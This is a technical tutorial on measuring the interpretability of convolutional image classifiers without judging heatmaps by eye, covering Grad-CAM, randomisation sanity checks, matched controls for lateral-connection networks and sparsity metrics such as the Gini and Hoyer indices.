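# Measuring the interpretability of convolutional image classifiers without relying on visual inspection of heatmaps

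## What heatmaps show and why looking at them is not a measurement

The interpretability of a neural network is the degree to which a person can understand how it gets from its input to its output. For convolutional networks, a standard design for sorting images into classes, researchers often judge interpretability by eye. They draw coloured maps, called heatmaps, over a handful of images for each network and call the network with the tidier heatmaps more interpretable. Several families of numerical measures offer an alternative. How much of this visual inspection they can replace depends on what the heatmaps contain.

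### Layers, units and class scores

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of pixel values. The first layer slides a set of small filters, often three pixels by three, across the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the values under it by its own numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. A function called a ReLU then usually replaces negative sums with zero. Each filter produces a new grid, with large values where the image matches the filter's pattern. This output channel is called a *unit*, and its grid of values is the unit's *activation map* for that image. The next layer applies its filters to the whole stack of activation maps. Later layers do the same, with occasional steps that shrink the grids. Early units tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to textures and parts of objects. At the end, the network combines the last maps into one score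 per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many labelled images so that the correct class scores higher.

The word "heatmap" refers to two things here. An *activation map* drawn in colour shows where one unit responds. An *attribution map*, often called a saliency map, scores each pixel or region by its importance to the network's output. A unit may respond strongly to grass in a photograph even though the network's "cow" score hardly depends on that unit, so the activation map can be bright where the attribution map is dark. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) sorts attribution methods into four families, three of which apply to convolutional networks: methods that compute gradients (how much the class score changes per small change in each pixel), methods that alter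 the image and record the effect, and class activation mapping, which combines activation maps into a weighted sum.

### Grad-CAM

The most familiar method of the weighted-sum kind is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of unit $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in the last convolutional layer, $y^c$ for the score of class $c$, and $Z$ for the number of positions. Each unit gets a weight, the average gradient of the class score over the unit's map:

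$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Take a layer with two units and maps of two positions by two:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

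The gradients average to $\alpha_1 = 8/4 = 2$ and $\alpha_2 = -4/4 = -1$, so

$$2A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}7&-3\\2&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^c=\begin{pmatrix}7&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Unit 2 is most active at the top right, so its activation map would be brightest there. But the Grad-CAM map is zero at that position, because activity in unit 2 lowers the class score. The bottom right gets a value of 2 even though unit 1 has a gradient of zero there and unit 2 is inactive. This happens because averaging the gradient spreads a unit's importance over its whole activation map, including places where a small change would not affect the score.

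In VGG-16, a widely used network, the heatmap is computed on a 14 by 14 grid. Software then stretches it to the size of the image by interpolation, which produces the smooth blobs. In ResNet-50, another common network, the last grid is only 7 by 7 for an image of the same size, so the blobs are broader regardless of what the network has learned.

### Ways of wiring a network

Comparisons of interpretability often set networks with different connectivity side by side.

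| Wiring | Example | What feeds a layer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | VGG | The previous layer's output and nothing else |
| Parallel branches | GoogLeNet | The previous output, which several branches process side by side; the block stacks their results as separate channels |
| Residual | ResNet | The previous output; the block adds its own result to an unchanged copy of its input, $x + F(x)$ |
| Dense | DenseNet | The outputs of all earlier layers in the same block, stacked |
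| Pruned | Any of the above | As before, minus weights or whole units that someone removed, usually because they seemed to contribute little |
| Lateral | Various research designs | The previous output plus signals from other units in the same layer |

How a network joins its branches affects what one can say about a single unit. *CNN Fixations* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) traces a prediction back through the network to the pixels behind it, using a different rule for each kind of join. When branches are kept as separate channels, each channel comes from exactly one branch, which can be identified from the channel's number. In a residual block the two paths are added, so the method compares their contributions at each position and follows the larger one. Because the paths are added, a unit at the block's output is partly a copy of the same channel one block earlier. This fits what Selvaraju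 and colleagues saw in a 200-layer ResNet, where Grad-CAM maps changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the network reduced its spatial resolution.

### What a viewer can and cannot see

Some evidence suggests that people can tell two networks apart by their heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, using images that both classified correctly. They showed 54 crowdworkers a map from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average score was +1.00 for maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, and +1.27 for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map. But the study compared only one pair of networks, which also differ in depth and filter size,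 and its design doesn't show which of these differences the viewers noticed.

Most visual comparisons are far less controlled than that. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, observe that researchers had compared class activation methods mainly by looking at the heatmaps. The standard ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, but a printed figure has room for perhaps ten, so somebody has to choose which ones to show. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that this choice can unintentionally favour one conclusion, and they compare a heatmap to a Rorschach test in which researchers find their own expectations.

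Colour scaling can also hide how strongly the class score depends on the highlighted units. Plotting software commonly assigns each map's lowest value to one end of the colour scale and its highest value to the other. Dividing every gradient in the worked example by a hundred would therefore leave the picture unchanged, even though the class score would depend on those units a hundred times less. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed this effect on handwritten digits. As they replaced a network's weights with random ones, the total attribution over the image fell towards zero, but the rescaled pictures stayed as vivid as before. Many plots also drop the sign, so evidence for and against a class gets the same colour.

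A viewer already knows where the cat in a photograph is, so a map that highlights the cat looks right. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the two animals, although the probabilities of those classes had dropped below $10^{-16}$. The researchers took this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that a well-placed map is no evidence that the network has recognised anything.

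### The weight-randomisation test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known demonstration that sensible-looking maps can mislead. They computed an attribution map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the top, until nothing learned remained. After randomizing each layer, they recomputed the map and measured its similarity to the original. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

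When Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with parallel branches, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, however much of the network was randomized. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, fell in between. A bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks had been randomized, but the correlation between signed values dropped to zero almost at once. In a second test, networks trained on shuffled labels also produced maps that a casual viewer could accept. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no network. People expect an explanation to pick out the outlines of objects, and edges follow those outlines.

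Both kinds of map in the crowdworker study were of the sort that failed. Adebayo and colleagues note that a map that ignores the learned weights may still reflect the architecture, so the workers may have been distinguishing two architectures rather than two sets of learned features. This possibility is a problem for anyone who wants to compare networks with different architectures.

Objections have narrowed what the test can establish, and the first came before the paper itself. Sundararajan and Taly were answering *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier workshop paper by the same group that had reported correlations near 1.0 for Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in these images are black, and with a black baseline the method always gives them zero. Two maps that share that many zeros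 correlate highly even if the rest is random. With the black pixels left out, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what two random vectors give when both are multiplied by the same image, and with signs kept it fell to zero.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attributed the similarity between maps from trained and random networks to the test images. If a picture contains a single centred object, both networks may produce maps of that object, so the similarity can't be used to judge the method. They joined pairs of ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of classes. Guided Backpropagation then marked only the espresso, while the maps from untrained networks covered both halves, so the method passed the check on this task. However, their evidence consists largely of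 example maps, so some of the doubts above also apply to it.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives the most damaging analysis of the randomisation test. The original test relied partly on SSIM, a similarity index that depends on how far two image patches vary together. Noise doesn't vary together with anything, so a method that outputs noise gets an almost perfect result. Binder, Weber and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation, which fails the test, beat plain gradients when they blurred the highlighted regions and recorded the drop in the class score. Random weights also don't erase everything, because channels that were strongly active below the randomised layers will probably still dominate the output above them.

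Wiring matters here too. In a residual network one can write the output, approximately, as

$$f(x;\theta) = A(x;\theta) + B(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the randomised weights and $B$ for what travels along the skip connection. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed close to their old values and so did the maps. That is correct behaviour, since the network itself had barely changed. It follows that a similarity score from a plain network and one from a residual network are not on the same scale. They recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check on a method, never as a ranking.

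*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) proposed two repaired versions of the check. One uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise, and the other drops the similarity index and records how much more complex the map becomes once all weights are random. Current papers mostly run the original with adjustments. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for example, leaves out SSIM because of Binder's findings. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, the rank correlation for Grad-CAM fell to 0.39 once the final classifier was random, while for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, it stayed at 0.75. That check used 40 images of apple diseases, so the figures are rough, but the gap is wide. None of the critics dispute that a map should depend on the network it is meant to explain, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution*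 (2026) describes passing the check as necessary but not sufficient.

### From impressions to claims that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos attribute these episodes to researchers' habit of building intuitions from striking pictures and seldom turning them into statements that an experiment could refute. They illustrate the difference with a series of increasingly testable hypotheses about units that respond selectively to one feature. The first, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, is untestable because no result would contradict it. The second, "If selectivity matters, such units should exist", can be refuted, but finding a few such units proves little without an estimate of how many would occur by chance. The third predicts that switching off selective units will lower accuracy. The strongest also predicts by how much and on which images. For example, switching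 off curve detectors should lower accuracy in proportion to their selectivity, mainly on pictures of round things. With this version, Leavitt and Morcos also give an alternative hypothesis, that the network represents the feature in combinations of units, and specify what result would favour it.

A claim that one network's heatmaps "look cleaner" is hard to refute because it isn't quantified. Putting a number on it helps but doesn't make it a rigorous test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that methods that intervene on a network's internals come closer to one, but that a real test needs a stable target for the intervention, predictable effects and a criterion for failure fixed in advance.

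One first has to decide what the number describes. It can describe the map: how concentrated its values are, how much of them falls on the object, or whether the regions it marks affect the class score. Ground truth for the map is only partly available, because people can annotate where an object is but not which evidence a network used (*SVD-Fusion CAM*, 2026). The number can also describe the network's units, without using a heatmap, by recording whether each one responds to a single nameable thing or to several unrelated ones. Or it can describe human understanding, which requires experiments with people. These measures can disagree. A network whose units each match one concept can still give diffuse attribution maps if its scores depend on many units, and in the user studies that Leavitt and Morcos review, attribution maps gave people little or no help in predicting what a network would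 do.

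## Turn the visual impression into a testable claim and match the networks

Claims about heatmaps often rest on a single sentence describing a figure. For example, in *Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN*, Park, Zhang and Choe (2025) added lateral connections to a small convolutional network and saw that "the background becomes darker and the foreground brighter", which they took to mean that the response becomes sparser. Testing such a description requires separating its claims and then ruling out other differences between the networks.

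### The lateral-connection study

The baseline in this study has two convolutional layers of eight units each. Its filters are seven pixels wide, and it takes grey images of 48 by 48 pixels. The laterally connected version runs the second layer in a loop. With $I$ for the image, $W_{AFF}$ and $W_{LAT}$ for the filters of the two layers, $*$ for convolution and $R$ for the ReLU:

$$O_{AFF} = R(W_{AFF} * I), \qquad O_{LAT}(t) = R\big(W_{LAT} * (O_{AFF} + O_{LAT}(t-1))\big)$$

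Before the first pass there is no lateral output, so $O_{LAT}(-1)=0$ and loop 0 is the same as the baseline calculation. In every later loop, the layer adds its previous output to the first layer's output and applies the same filters again, so the number of weights does not depend on the number of loops.

The figure that the sentence is based on shows the response to one image from each of four datasets after zero to five loops. Each panel is the sum of all eight activation maps. Park and colleagues also computed two statistics over many images: kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest, and the number of zeros. Both rose with the number of loops, which gives "sparser" some numerical support. Neither statistic uses the position of the object, so the part about background and foreground has no numerical support.

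We can't settle that part from the picture alone. Suppose that the average background activation doubles from 1 to 2 over the loops, while activation on the object rises from 4 to 16. If the software draws each panel from black at zero to white at the panel's highest value, the background drops from a quarter of full brightness to an eighth, so it looks darker even though it is twice as active. Park and colleagues don't state how they scaled the colours. Summing the units also hides whether the background darkened because every unit responds in fewer places or because a few units that used to respond everywhere have stopped responding.

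### From one sentence to separate claims

The table lists possible readings of the sentence. The last two go beyond what Park and colleagues wrote, but "more interpretable" usually implies them.

| Possible meaning | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Background activity falls | Mean activation outside the object's outline, without rescaling | It stays level or rises over the loops |
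| Object activity rises | Mean activation inside the outline, without rescaling | It stays level or falls |
| Activity shifts towards the object | Localisation: the share of the map's total inside the outline | The share is no higher than at loop 0, or no higher than a random or centre-weighted map would get |
| Each unit responds in fewer places | Sparsity of each unit's own map | Only the summed map becomes sparser |
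| Fewer units respond to an image | Sparsity across the units of the layer | As many units are active as before |
| The class score depends more on the object | Faithfulness: the change in output when noise replaces object or background pixels | Noise in the background does as much damage |
| Units become easier to name | Matches between units and labelled concepts, and disentanglement | No more units match a single concept |
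| People understand the network better | An experiment in which people predict its output | Their predictions don't improve |

A gradient map can highlight an object that the network does not mainly rely on. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) studied a different kind of lateral connection, on which Cohen has a patent pending. A fixed rule, adapted from the cellular automaton Game of Life, adjusts each unit's output according to the neighbouring values in the layer's input. In a fully connected network with this rule, the gradient of the class score was larger on handwritten digits than on the background. Yet noise on the background lowered accuracy to 79.8%, while noise on the same number of digit pixels lowered it only to 85.3%. In a convolutional network with the rule, the gradient and the noise test agreed. Noise on the digit lowered accuracy to 60.5%, while noise on the background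 left it at 96.3%.

### Writing the prediction

Once one has chosen a row of the table, the impression can become a prediction such as this:

> On 1,000 test photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, the share of activation on the object will be at least five percentage points higher in networks with five lateral loops than in feed-forward networks of equal accuracy and receptive field. This gap will be larger than the gap between untrained copies of the two designs, and it will have the same sign for every seed.

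The five points are arbitrary, but one has to fix some margin before looking at the results. The clause about untrained copies follows *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), which recommends that a hypothesis about a network's mechanism predict something different from what an untrained network would show. Cohen and Gilmore's convolutional networks show why this matters. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of the average gradient per pixel on the digit divided by the average off it, so +1 means ten times as much on the digit. During training, the score rose from +0.89 to +1.13 in the networks with the lateral rule and fell from +1.09 to +0.47 in the plain ones. Most of the final gap therefore arose because the plain networks lost localisation, but from the trained scores alone one might conclude that the rule pulls the gradient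 towards the digit.

The baseline also has to be a separately trained feed-forward network. Park and colleagues label loop 0 as equivalent to the feed-forward network, but only the calculation is equivalent, because the weights were trained for a network that loops. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021) deals with a similar problem in a network with feedback. That network's first time step is purely feed-forward, but its features come from training on a different objective, so the study also trained a separate feed-forward network to classify images. In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) found that the first pass of their laterally connected network reached 57.71% accuracy on ImageNet, against 58.42% for a feed-forward network trained separately. This gap is small, but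 the gap in an interpretability score could be larger. Comparing loop 0 with loop 5 is still the right way to find out what looping does inside one trained network.

### What to hold equal

Park and colleagues matched the two networks on number of units, map size and number of convolutional weights (3,528 excluding biases, with 392 in the first layer and 3,136 in the second). However, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the baseline averaged 49.95% accuracy over five runs, while the network with five loops averaged 58.62%. A network that recognises more objects might respond more strongly to objects whatever its wiring, so some of the change in the maps could come from accuracy alone.

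The receptive field, the area of the image that can influence a unit at one position, differs even more. A filter seven pixels wide covers 7 pixels, a second one on top of it extends this to 13, and each loop adds another 6. After five loops a unit can draw on an area 43 pixels wide, nearly the whole image. Its response to a patch of background can then depend on what surrounds the patch, which is mostly impossible with a 13-pixel field. Widening the baseline's second filter to 37 pixels would give the same 43-pixel field but take 28 times as many weights in that layer. Another control, dilation, keeps the seven-by-seven filter and spaces its weights six pixels apart, which also gives a 43-pixel field but adds no weights.

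Loops also add depth. With five loops, the network applies its lateral filters six times, while the baseline applies its second layer once. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, found that networks that reuse their filters behave much like deeper feed-forward networks, so depth is a serious alternative explanation for the darkening. If depth is responsible, a feed-forward network with six separate sets of lateral filters should show the same effect. That network would have 19,208 weights, more than five times as many as the looped network.

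No single control matches everything. For example, when Spoerer and colleagues added lateral connections to their baseline network, its parameter count rose from 11.0 to 28.9 million, so they built three larger feed-forward networks to compensate.

| Network | What changes from the baseline | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 11.0 | 58.42% |
| Larger filters | Receptive field and connections per unit | 39.8 | 56.46% |
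| More units | Units per layer | 40.0 | 60.34% |
| Deeper | Number of layers | 28.9 | 62.68% |
| Lateral | Connections within layers, run as loops | 28.9 | 64.37% |

*Recurrent Connectivity Aids Recognition of Partly Occluded Objects* (2019) prefers larger filters as a control because they give each unit more connections, as lateral wiring does, whereas adding units changes what the network can represent. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* also considers filter size the best control, though a coarse one. But in the table this control is furthest from the lateral network in accuracy, probably because it overfits. The deeper network comes closest in accuracy and matches the parameter count, but it has extra layers. Spoerer and colleagues also unrolled the loops into a feed-forward network with the same sequence of computations, which raised the parameter count to 212.7 million. *Recurrent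 networks improve neural response prediction* (2021) instead removed layers from the recurrent network until the sizes matched, which again changes the depth.

Running several controls with different flaws is therefore better than looking for a perfect one. If the lateral network differs in the same direction from all three controls (wider, deeper and dilated), connectivity is the most likely explanation.

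Comparing networks with equal unit counts can still be misleading, because many of the units may be inactive. In Cohen and Gilmore's ten-layer fully connected networks, only 67 to 78 of 1,000 sampled units in the plain version responded to the input after training, compared with 901 in the version with the lateral rule. In a graph linking units with correlated activity, about 70% of the plain network's units appeared isolated, but rounding errors in the inactive units had taken up many of the links. When Cohen and Gilmore rebuilt the graph from active units only, the isolated share on handwritten digits was 17%, compared with 22% for the lateral network.

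The next table gives the usual sign of a mismatch for each factor, and what to do if one can't remove it.

| Factor | How a mismatch shows in the scores | If matching is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and recipe | Copies of one design trained in different ways differ as much as the two designs do | Score several recipes per design and treat their spread as the margin of error |
| Accuracy | Within one design, the score rises or falls with accuracy from checkpoint to checkpoint | Plot the score against accuracy for both designs |
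| Parameter count | The score moves when one enlarges the plain network | Test plain networks both smaller and larger than the other design |
| Number of units | Layer totals differ but averages per active unit agree | Use those averages, or draw equal random samples of active units |
| Receptive field | A plain network with wider or dilated filters shows the same change | Compare layers whose fields are similar |
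| Resolution of the final map | The gap shrinks when one averages the finer map down to the coarser grid | Score both networks on the coarser grid |

Resolution needs particular care with sparsity scores, because a change in grid size alone can change them. Using "the same" training recipe should mean searching equally hard for good settings for each network, since a learning rate that suits one design may work poorly for the other.

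Researchers often have only published networks and can't retrain them. Nishankar and colleagues compared eight such networks, with roughly 9 to 88 million parameters, and drew conclusions only about the direction in which scores changed between architectures, not how much they changed. That limit is sensible, though with few networks even the direction can be due to differences in network size or training recipe.

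### Choosing corresponding layers

A pruned network and its original have the same layers, so one can compare them layer by layer, counting only the surviving units. Other pairs often can't be matched by layer number, since the tenth layer of a ResNet, for example, has no natural counterpart in a VGG. For class activation maps on convolutional networks, Nishankar and colleagues use the last feature map before the classifier and don't search for a layer that scores better. For earlier stages, a reasonable rule is to compare the last map at each spatial resolution. Grad-CAM maps in a deep ResNet changed most where the resolution dropped, so choosing a layer one or two blocks away within the same stage should matter less.

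One also has to decide where in each block to read the activations. With parallel branches, the right place is after the block concatenates their outputs, because a single branch holds only some of the units and may have a different receptive field from the others. In a residual block, it is after the addition, because the branch $F(x)$ alone omits part of what the next block receives, and on the same side of the ReLU as in the plain network. Dense blocks are harder because their output repeats channels from earlier layers, so a score for the complete stack mixes several depths. Scoring the newest channels separately shows whether the older ones account for the result. In a network with lateral loops, the right place is the output of the final loop, which feeds the classifier.

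Researchers should settle all this before computing any scores. Leavitt and Morcos warn about "researcher degrees of freedom", the many small choices that let a researcher arrive at a preferred result, and a free choice among fifty layers leaves a lot of room for this. Repeating the comparison on neighbouring layers is a useful check that takes little extra compute. If the ranking of the two networks changes from one layer to the next, the result depends on the layer and can't be attributed to connectivity.

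### One rule for signed and unsigned maps

Units with a tanh function, which squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1, can have negative values, unlike ReLU units. Maps in a second design by Park and colleagues, which separates excitatory from inhibitory connections, can also have negative values. So can plain gradient attribution maps, but not Grad-CAM maps.

If four positions have the values −4, 0, 1 and 3, stretching them directly to the range from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0.57, 0.71 and 1, so the inactive second position looks more than half active. Taking absolute values first gives 1, 0, 0.25 and 0.75, which moves the peak to the first position. Setting the negative value to 0 first gives 0, 0, 0.33 and 1. The three versions would get different scores for both sparsity and localisation, although the network is the same.

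Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values and then rescale every map to the range from 0 to 1. Taking absolute values is suitable for finding regions that matter either for or against the class, while keeping only positive values is suitable for finding regions that support it. Either rule can work if it is applied to both networks. However, Grad-CAM's final ReLU discards negative values, and taking absolute values afterward can't restore them, so a fair comparison with a signed map requires removing that ReLU. If it isn't clear which rule to use, one can run both and trust only a difference that appears under each.

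Rescaling a map also removes its overall level, so testing the claims in the first two rows of the table of claims requires raw values. But raw values are not comparable between networks. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten makes the activations in between ten times larger without changing the network's outputs. "The background gets darker" can therefore be tested with raw values across the loops of one network, but comparing two networks requires ratios, such as the share of activation on the object.

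### Comparing checkpoints at equal accuracy

When two designs differ in accuracy, researchers can match them by stopping the more accurate one early. Cohen and Gilmore did this with two-layer fully connected networks. They first trained both designs for a fixed period and noted the best validation accuracy each of five lateral networks reached. They set the target half a point below the lowest of those five values, then retrained each network from its original starting weights until it came within a quarter of a point of the target.

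Matching the two networks on accuracy leaves them at different stages of training. Here the plain network was at an early stage and the lateral one at a late stage, and for robustness to noise that difference was enough to change which network did better. The plain network's loss of accuracy under noise shrank from about 13 points to 4.5 over 500 passes through the handwritten digits. With the lateral rule, the loss grew during training, for example from 2.1 to 6.2 points on a set of Japanese characters. On three of four datasets, the lateral network lost less accuracy than the plain one early in training but more by the end. These results come from one seed per design and concern robustness, so they don't show that interpretability scores behave the same way. They are still reason enough to report the comparison at both equal accuracy and equal training time, and to credit connectivity only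 with a difference that appears in both.

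## Measure how concentrated activations and heatmaps are

Park and colleagues concluded that lateral loops make a network's response sparser. "Sparse" can describe four different sets of numbers, and a network can be sparse in one and dense in another.

| Sparse over | Numbers that go into the score | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | One map's values on one image | The unit or heatmap marks a small area |
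| Units | One value per unit in a layer, for one image | Few units respond to the image |
| Images | One unit's values over many images | The unit responds to few images |
| Connections | The network's weights | Most connections are absent or close to zero |

Scoring concentration over units or images requires reducing each unit's map for each image to one number, usually the map's sum or maximum. Suppose a layer has four units and is shown four images. If each unit responds to a different image, three quarters of the units are inactive on any given image. The same fraction is inactive if one unit responds equally to all four images and the others never respond, but then the layer's responses don't distinguish the images. The two cases have the same score over units but different scores over images.

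Sparse connections don't guarantee sparse maps. In a single-layer network they do, because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by its weight, so a weight of zero gives an attribution of zero. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, found that this link is much weaker in deep networks. They trained some convolutional networks with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and others on images altered to provoke mistakes (adversarial training). On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the maps' Gini index, a sparsity score defined below, by 0.022 over ordinary training, while adversarial training raised it by 0.081 and reduced accuracy less. Pruning connections can even make maps less sparse. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*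 (2026), example Grad-CAM maps became diffuse or weak after one common method had removed 95% of the connections, because the gradients that weight the units had collapsed.

### Formulas for concentration

Take the absolute values of a map, or of any other list in the table, and sort them so that $c_1 \le c_2 \le \dots \le c_N$. The simplest score is the fraction of zeros, $Z = \#\{i : c_i = 0\}/N$. Two others use all the values:

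$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c_k}{\sum_j c_j}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}, \qquad \text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt N - \sum_j c_j \big/ \sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}{\sqrt N - 1}$$

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. It is 0 when all values are equal and $1 - 1/N$ when one of $N$ positions holds the whole total. That maximum is 0.75 for four positions and 0.98 for a 7 by 7 map. Hoyer sparseness compares the sum of the values with the square root of their summed squares, and runs from 0 to exactly 1.

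Entropy-based complexity, which *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) proposed for attribution maps, runs the other way, so lower means more concentrated. It turns the values into shares of the total and takes their entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad E = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

$E$ is 0 when only one position is nonzero and $\ln N$ when the map is uniform. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

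Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, introduced a simpler score, the maximum of the map divided by its mean. They first rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, so the score is one over the rescaled mean.

All of these need only the map. Effective complexity, from Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, also needs the network. One holds the $k$ highest-scoring features of the image fixed, varies the others and records the average loss $\ell$ relative to the original prediction $y^*$. The score is the smallest $k$ that keeps this loss under a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$:

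$$k^* = \min\big\{k : \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y^*, f(x_{\text{top }k}, X_{\text{rest}}))\big] < \varepsilon\big\}$$

If the average loss is 0.08 with only the top region fixed and 0.03 with the top two fixed, a tolerance of 0.05 gives an effective complexity of 2.

Other researchers use the name "effective complexity" for different calculations. *DocXEval* (2026) removes groups of features, starting with the lowest-scoring, until the output varies too much, and reports the share that is left. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) counts the absolute values above a threshold without running the network. Published values of "effective complexity" may therefore not be comparable.

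### What a sparsity measure should do

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) sets out six criteria, most borrowed from the study of wealth, and tests fifteen measures against them. The table gives the paper's results for Gini, Hoyer and kurtosis. The columns for entropy (with its sign reversed) and the fraction of zeros follow directly from the formulas.

| Criterion | Requirement | Gini | Hoyer | Entropy | Kurtosis | Zeros |
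|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving value from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Scaling | Multiplying every entry by the same number changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every entry lowers sparsity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cloning | Copying the whole list changes nothing | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
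| Bill Gates | Sparsity keeps rising as one entry grows without limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Babies | Adding an entry of zero raises sparsity | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Of the fifteen measures, only Gini met all six properties. Hoyer missed only Cloning, which Hurley and Rickard call arguable for some uses and which doesn't matter when all the lists have the same length. A later measure, the PQ Index from *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (2023), also meets all six. One version divides Hoyer's numerator by $\sqrt N$ instead of $\sqrt N - 1$, which is enough to satisfy Cloning.

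Kurtosis and the number of zeros, the two statistics used for the lateral-connection result, both fail the Robin Hood criterion. Moving 0.01 from the middle entry of (0.3, 1, 2) to the smallest makes the list more even but slightly raises its kurtosis. When Hurley and Rickard raised the share of zeros in lists of zeros and ones, kurtosis barely changed until the lists were very sparse. Both statistics rose with the number of loops, so Park and colleagues' maps probably did become sparser, but the Gini index would be better evidence.

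Gomez's ratio was not among the fifteen. It fails Robin Hood, because (0, 1, 1, 6) and (0, 0, 2, 6) have the same maximum and mean. It also fails Rising Tide, because the rescaling subtracts the lowest value. The map (10, 11, 11, 16) therefore scores 3.0, the same as (0, 1, 1, 6), although its Gini index is only 0.09. A network that responds strongly to the entire background can score the same as one that ignores the background.

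### Maps of different resolution

Cloning matters when comparing networks because their final maps often differ in size. If two networks respond to the same area of an image but one's map has twice the resolution in each direction, each cell of the coarser map corresponds to four cells of the finer one.

Take a map with the four values (0, 1, 1, 6). They sum to 8, so the Gini index is

$$1 - 2\left(\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{2.5}{4} + \tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{1.5}{4} + \tfrac68\cdot\tfrac{0.5}{4}\right) = 1 - 0.4375 \approx 0.56$$

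The squares sum to 38, so Hoyer sparseness is $2 - 8/\sqrt{38} \approx 0.70$. The shares are 0, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/4, so the entropy is 0.74 nats. The table shows the effect of a finer grid.

| Map | Gini | Hoyer | Entropy | $\ln N$ − entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 6) | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| (0, 1, 1, 6), each cell copied four times | 0.56 | 0.47 | 2.12 | 0.65 |
| (0, 0, 1, 6), each cell copied four times | 0.68 | 0.57 | 1.80 | 0.98 |
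| (0, 1, 1, 6), enlarged to 4 by 4 by bilinear interpolation | 0.48 | 0.34 | 2.38 | 0.39 |

Copying the cells doesn't change the Gini index, but it lowers the Hoyer score and nearly triples the entropy. This can reverse a ranking. The copied (0, 0, 1, 6) map is more concentrated than the uncopied (0, 1, 1, 6) map, yet it scores as less concentrated on both Hoyer and entropy.

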